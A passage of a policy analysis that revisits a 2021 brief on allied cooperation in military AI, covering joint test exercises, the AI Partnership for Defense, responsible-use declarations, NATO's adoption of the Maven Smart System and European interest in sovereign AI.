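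About 450 personnel from the five countries took part, and more than 100 engineers worked on the software. Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States had each written parts of a control program called Allied Impact, which was meant to let a single operator control 17 unmanned vehicles and to recommend how to use them. Stanley-Lockman considers the trial a good model because the same partners developed the software and then tried it in an exercise. She does not report how well a single operator managed or how often the recommendations were right, so her account is better evidence that allies can build such software together than that the software was ready for use.

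She also wants militaries to reuse exercise data in later AI tests. For instance, a 2019 NATO exercise off Portugal involved 800 personnel and dozens of unmanned systems, and could have produced many useful recordings. Whether anyone stored them in a usable form is, in her words, "a separate question." Allies would need to agree on formats and access before an exercise, because missing information about the weather or a vehicle's position is difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

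A more recent coalition experiment, DASH 3, tested decision-making instead of vehicles. The US Air Force ran it in Las Vegas in 2025 with personnel from Canada and Britain. Battle managers, the officers who match aircraft and other forces to tasks, worked through simulated problems, and the Air Force compared their plans with the software's plans. It reported that the software was up to 90 percent faster. Evaluators judged 97 percent of the best program's plans workable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made without it.

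These results are striking, but they compare the best program with the human teams as a whole, which favors the software. A simulation also leaves out much of the confusion and pressure of a real battle. And some allies may be unable to carry out a plan that is tactically valid. A future trial could test this by giving officers from each country the same recommendations and recording which ones their national rules would allow.

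### The AI Partnership for Defense

The AI Partnership for Defense could include some partners outside NATO and the Five Eyes because it is a discussion forum rather than a negotiated agreement, and joining it creates no duty to defend other members. In 2021 its 16 participants included Japan and South Korea, which are U.S. allies outside NATO, and Finland, Israel, Singapore and Sweden, which had no mutual defense treaty with the United States. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, so the forum now adds less to their ties with the United States than it did then.

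The first two meetings, starting in 2020, dealt with the responsible use of AI, and the third added staff training and recruitment. Stanley-Lockman thought such discussions could help countries reconcile their laws and rules on data. She expected later meetings to take up more concrete subjects.

The eleventh meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, on June 25, 2025, was about choosing uses for AI and putting them into practice. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon office that hosted it, described presentations on autonomous missions and prototypes. The partnership still had 16 participating defense institutions, although it had been open to expansion from the start. CDAO credits it with stronger collaboration but names no joint test, shared dataset or common software that came out of it. The members may have learned a good deal from one another, but that would be hard to see from outside.

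The host has changed more than the membership. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center became part of the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, in 2022. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (November 2026) reported that the office had been renamed again. The change followed a September 29 executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. The order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, and the Pentagon said that existing defense partnerships would continue. The new term may still confuse allies because it differs from the one in NATO's strategies, particularly since many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

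### From common principles to A Coruña

Stanley-Lockman hoped this kind of cooperation would bring democratic countries closer together on how to use military AI. For a time the United States led a much larger effort toward the same goal. In February 2023 the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries eventually endorsed. The declaration isn't legally binding, but its signatories say they will carry out legal reviews, train personnel, test systems for well-defined uses and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

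The declaration overlaps considerably with NATO's principles, so it extended similar commitments to many countries outside the alliance. It also has a similar weakness, because two governments can promise adequate testing and still disagree about what is adequate. The declaration has no inspectors or common tests to settle such disagreements.

In February 2026, the United States and China did not join a nonbinding declaration at an international summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. The declaration covered human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing, and only 35 of the 85 countries present joined it. The United States had supported the statement at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, which China also declined to endorse.

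Reuters reported two explanations from people at the summit. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their rivals do not. Other delegates said that strained relations between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about how those relations would develop, had made some countries hesitant to sign. Both are plausible reasons for the low number of signatures, but neither is an official American explanation. The second fits countries waiting to see what the United States would do better than it fits the United States itself.

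A refusal to sign makes it harder for allies to take for granted that American forces test their systems and keep them under human control, though it does not show that those practices have stopped. ICDS notes that European governments had assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with the principles both sides had agreed on. A buyer that no longer trusts this assumption needs to see the test results or run its own tests.

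## Influence on policy and the test of later events

No public evidence ties a particular government decision to *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*. Several later policies resemble Stanley-Lockman's proposals, including NATO's 2024 plan to test AI at allied centers. But officials could have arrived at these policies without reading the paper, since many of its ideas were already circulating when she wrote it, and she took some of them from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

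A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2024), for example, would have the Pentagon set up a working group with other countries on AI and mutual security. The group would coordinate military commanders' work on interoperability and AI testing, and the Pentagon would report to Congress on it every six months. Stanley-Lockman had also linked testing to interoperability, but she wanted to use existing bodies where possible, while the amendment called for a new one. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, also studied cooperation with allies in 2024, but that does not by itself show that her paper influenced the board.

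The personal links to NATO are stronger. Stanley-Lockman thanks Edward Hunter Christie, the lead consultant on NATO's 2021 AI strategy, for comments on the brief. She later worked in NATO's Innovation Unit, and in October 2021 the two published an article explaining the strategy in *NATO Review*, the alliance's magazine.

Some of the people behind the strategy therefore probably knew her arguments. But most of the drafting was presumably finished when the brief came out, because NATO adopted the strategy only two months later, and the brief mentions "the expected NATO AI Strategy." The influence could also have run in the other direction, if Christie's comments brought NATO's thinking into her work.

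### How large the Indo-Pacific gap was

Stanley-Lockman's finding about the Indo-Pacific is easier to check, because she lists the members of each arrangement.

| Arrangement in 2021 | Countries listed | European countries, including Turkey | Indo-Pacific countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bilateral test and evaluation agreements | 11 | 9 | 1 (Australia) |
| Reciprocal procurement memoranda | 26 | 22 | 1 (Japan) |
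| Separate quality assurance memoranda | 6 | 5 | 1 (South Korea) |
| AI Partnership for Defense | 16, including the United States | 9 | 4 (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea) |

The list of procurement memoranda omits one with Australia, which Stanley-Lockman mentions in an endnote. It is the only one that does not cover research, although other arrangements between the United States and Australia do. New Zealand is also missing from the first row because it takes part in shared testing only through the Five Eyes agreement.

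These corrections don't change the pattern, but the counts exaggerate it somewhat because Europe has many more U.S. allies and would fill most of any such list. The missing countries are a more serious problem. India had neither a test agreement nor a procurement memorandum. South Korea had only the quality assurance memorandum, which allowed the Pentagon to be reimbursed for live tests in limited cases.

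Stanley-Lockman suggests using existing agreements. Japan's memorandum could support joint research, and South Korea's could help spread good practice in checking AI systems. She also points to the polar research and testing arrangement that the United States has with Canada, New Zealand and four Nordic countries. The Quad, a partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, could copy it for the Indo-Pacific. The idea is attractive because the polar arrangement brings together countries that share an interest in one region, and only some of them are treaty allies. But a Quad version would still be a new agreement, with the delays she hoped to avoid.

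### AUKUS and newer agreements in Asia

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021, a month after the brief was published. The partnership is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its second part covers other military technology, including AI.

Its first AI trial took place at Upavon in southern England in April 2023. The three countries flew drones together to find and track military vehicles on the ground. According to the British government, they exchanged AI models and retrained models while the drones were in flight. Retraining in flight matters because engineers would otherwise have to wait until after the mission to update a model that performs badly in unfamiliar conditions. But the announcement did not include the models' error rates before or after retraining, so it is hard to judge how much the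 updates helped.

A second trial, in Australia later that year, tested American and British robotic ground vehicles against electronic attacks, including interference with their navigation. This is close to Stanley-Lockman's proposal that allies test their systems on each other's ranges. A Pentagon review in 2025 left AUKUS in place.

AUKUS is good evidence that close allies can share AI models as well as discuss them. It does much less to close the gap in Asia, because all three members belong to the Five Eyes and Australia was the one country in the region that already had its own test agreement with the United States.

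Japan's position has improved more. In January 2023, it signed a memorandum with the United States on research, development, testing and evaluation. That December, the two countries announced joint research on AI for uncrewed aircraft that could fly alongside Japan's next fighter. The memorandum provides some of the structure that Stanley-Lockman thought the region might need in the longer term. It also suggests that she was right to doubt that the older agreements would be enough.

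The United States also signed security of supply arrangements with Japan and South Korea in 2023 and with India in 2024. These help partners get urgent equipment and spare parts on time. Stanley-Lockman left such arrangements out of her toolbox because their terms have little to do with AI, so they are weak evidence here. India and the United States have also promoted links between their defense start-ups, but these links don't give either military access to the other's test data.

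The lessons from Europe that she wanted the Pentagon to study have only recently become more concrete. In August 2026, three researchers took up the idea in CSET's *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO*. They wanted the IP4 (NATO's Indo-Pacific partners Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand) to learn from how quickly NATO had adopted software that helps commanders make decisions.

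### NATO's version of Maven

The software was the Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the American company Palantir. It gathers data from many sources, analyzes them with AI and displays the results so that staff in different places can work from the same information. The US military uses it widely. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data.

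Stanley-Lockman writes little about Maven in the 2021 brief. She mentions that the Five Eyes had shared data for Project Maven, the Pentagon program from which the software grew, and treats this as a precedent for further cooperation. She did not foresee that NATO would buy a version of the software for its own headquarters.

NATO acquired the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled warfighting system, in 2025. The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, an announcement by the NATO Communications and Information Agency. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reported that the system reached full operational capability on June 22, 2026. By then it also had full security approval for classified networks.

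CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 study by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn, uses Maven to examine what this kind of software could do for allied forces. The authors look at four uses:

- Building a common picture of where friendly and enemy forces are.
- Supporting decisions about targets.
- Speeding up foreign disclosure, the process of deciding which information one country may release to another.
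- Translating between languages.

Foreign disclosure is probably the least familiar of these, but it is important to almost everything in the toolbox. An American officer who wants to send a report on an enemy radar to Polish and Swedish colleagues must find out which rules apply to each part, and a sentence that Poland may see might be off limits to Sweden. Software could save time by finding the relevant rules and marking the sentences that need attention, but it couldn't authorize the officer to release a protected sentence.

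That distinction fits the study's main conclusion that the biggest obstacles are political or bureaucratic. Coalitions have long struggled with incompatible networks and conflicting rules on classified information. They have used what the study calls "enormous spreadsheets" to track what each country's forces may and may not do. AI can help staff manage this complexity, but its extent depends on government decisions.

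CSET reports that security approval can take 18 months on American networks. NATO's Maven was a partial exception, receiving initial approval in six months and full approval in a year. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, describes NATO's team as eight people led by two US Army officers in *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. AFCEA also reported that the team had connected 15 other systems to Maven in less than a year.

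This is strong evidence that an alliance can move quickly when it wants a particular product, but weaker evidence that the product works well. Security approval means that a system may handle secret information, and a system can protect secrets while giving poor advice. NATO has also tried Maven in exercises. In Steadfast Deterrence 2026, Maven helped write the script and generate the opposing side's responses, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*. That work is useful, but a commander would learn little from it about how often Maven misidentifies a target.

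### Whether the will is still there

The purchase of Maven and Poland's decision to buy the same software for its own forces support, up to a point, Stanley-Lockman's assumption that the will to cooperate "is not in doubt." Adamowski (2026) reported Poland's decision at the end of November in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

Other governments have become less willing to depend on American companies. CSET found that allies face a political backlash over contracts with American suppliers, including Palantir and the companies that make generative AI. Recent US government actions against Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers, added to doubts about whether those companies would remain reliable. An ally that plans around an American model has to consider that a dispute in Washington could interrupt its access, even if the ally has no part in it.

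Many governments therefore want "sovereign AI," or AI they control themselves. France has gone further than most. Its army has developed its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, reported that France also planned to test its own AI command system alongside allies.

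The German Marshall Fund (2026) argues that many European governments also want their own defense technology industries for economic growth and manufacturing jobs, which discourages cooperation with the United States. Joint development would spread the gains more evenly, but a government trying to build up its own suppliers may not want to share those gains.

European independence is reasonable as insurance, because a country that can run its own system keeps some freedom of action if relations with Washington get worse. But it duplicates work and probably leaves a smaller budget for each system. More systems also mean more connections to build and test, which is why CSET warns that sovereign AI may complicate future operations.

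American officials tend to emphasize the disadvantages of going without American scale. AInauten's *US allies lack resources to keep pace on AI* quoted Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying of the closest US allies that "they don't have the resources that we do." He added that they also lacked the experience and scale, and that Washington was trying to help them avoid its mistakes. This agrees with Stanley-Lockman's claim that the gap in military AI was growing, though it is one official's judgment and he has an interest in allies choosing American technology. Allies with small defense budgets have a reason to buy from a large supplier, but the French worry about depending on that supplier.

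Stanley-Lockman's confidence about political will is in tension with her own 2021 warnings that Europeans might favor their own facilities and suppliers. The biggest change since then is that doubts now extend to the United States. In *Allies and partners*, Scott and Pan (2026) still call for coalitions on AI and common standards, but they write that decades-old alliances "are fraying."

Governments still seem to want their forces to be able to fight together, but many seem less sure that they want to rely on American software or American promises to do it. The toolbox was designed mainly to help allied forces fight together. A test agreement can help an ally confirm that a model works in the Norwegian Sea, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will still be available in five years.

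### Government tools for company software

Most of the toolbox's instruments date from a time when defense ministries and their contractors developed military technology to order, but much of the AI that militaries now want comes from companies that developed it for general use. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Anthropic has said that defense and intelligence agencies use its models to analyze intelligence, plan operations and do other important work.

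NATO's purchase of Maven raises a difficulty for Stanley-Lockman's approach. The purchase took six months, while the Pentagon's review of a single international agreement can take much longer. A ministry that can buy a finished product has less reason to spend years on joint research. Some of her proposals also assume that governments hold the things they want to exchange. A defense ministry can share its radar recordings with an ally, but not the training data of a commercial language model that it pays to use.

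Stanley-Lockman suggested adding an international side to the programs that send American military personnel to work inside firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. The low priority she gave to joint procurement looks doubtful now that so much AI is for sale, but her point about national preferences has held up fairly well. Poland and France both have procurement memoranda with the United States that make it easier to buy from an ally, yet only Poland has bought Maven, while France is developing its own system.

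The best reply on her behalf is that an ally has to test software and decide what data to put into it, whoever wrote the software. For example, a Polish headquarters might use Maven while a French one uses a French system. If the Poles want to send the French a list of suspected artillery positions, some of which come from American satellite pictures, someone must have the authority to release that information to France. The two systems must also describe positions in the same format. And the French officers need to know how often the model the Poles use mistakes a truck for a gun in snow, which they could learn from shared tests on a winter range.

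Repeated testing may be more necessary for commercial software because suppliers update it often. NATO's Maven can also run models from different companies, including Mistral in France and Meta in the United States. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) explains that users can add other companies' analytical tools while everyone still works from the same data. This should reduce dependence on any one model, though not on Palantir's platform. But each new model can make different mistakes, so a good test result for one is weak evidence that its replacement will work well.

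Governments would also need the right to run such tests. A company might let an American customer examine its model but object when the customer brings in Polish or Japanese engineers. The engineers could learn a lot by giving the model test cases and scoring its answers, without seeing how it works inside. To find out why the model failed, or whether someone had tampered with its training data, they would probably need the company's help. A test agreement between two defense ministries does not oblige a company to give that help, so each ministry would have to require it in its contract with the supplier.
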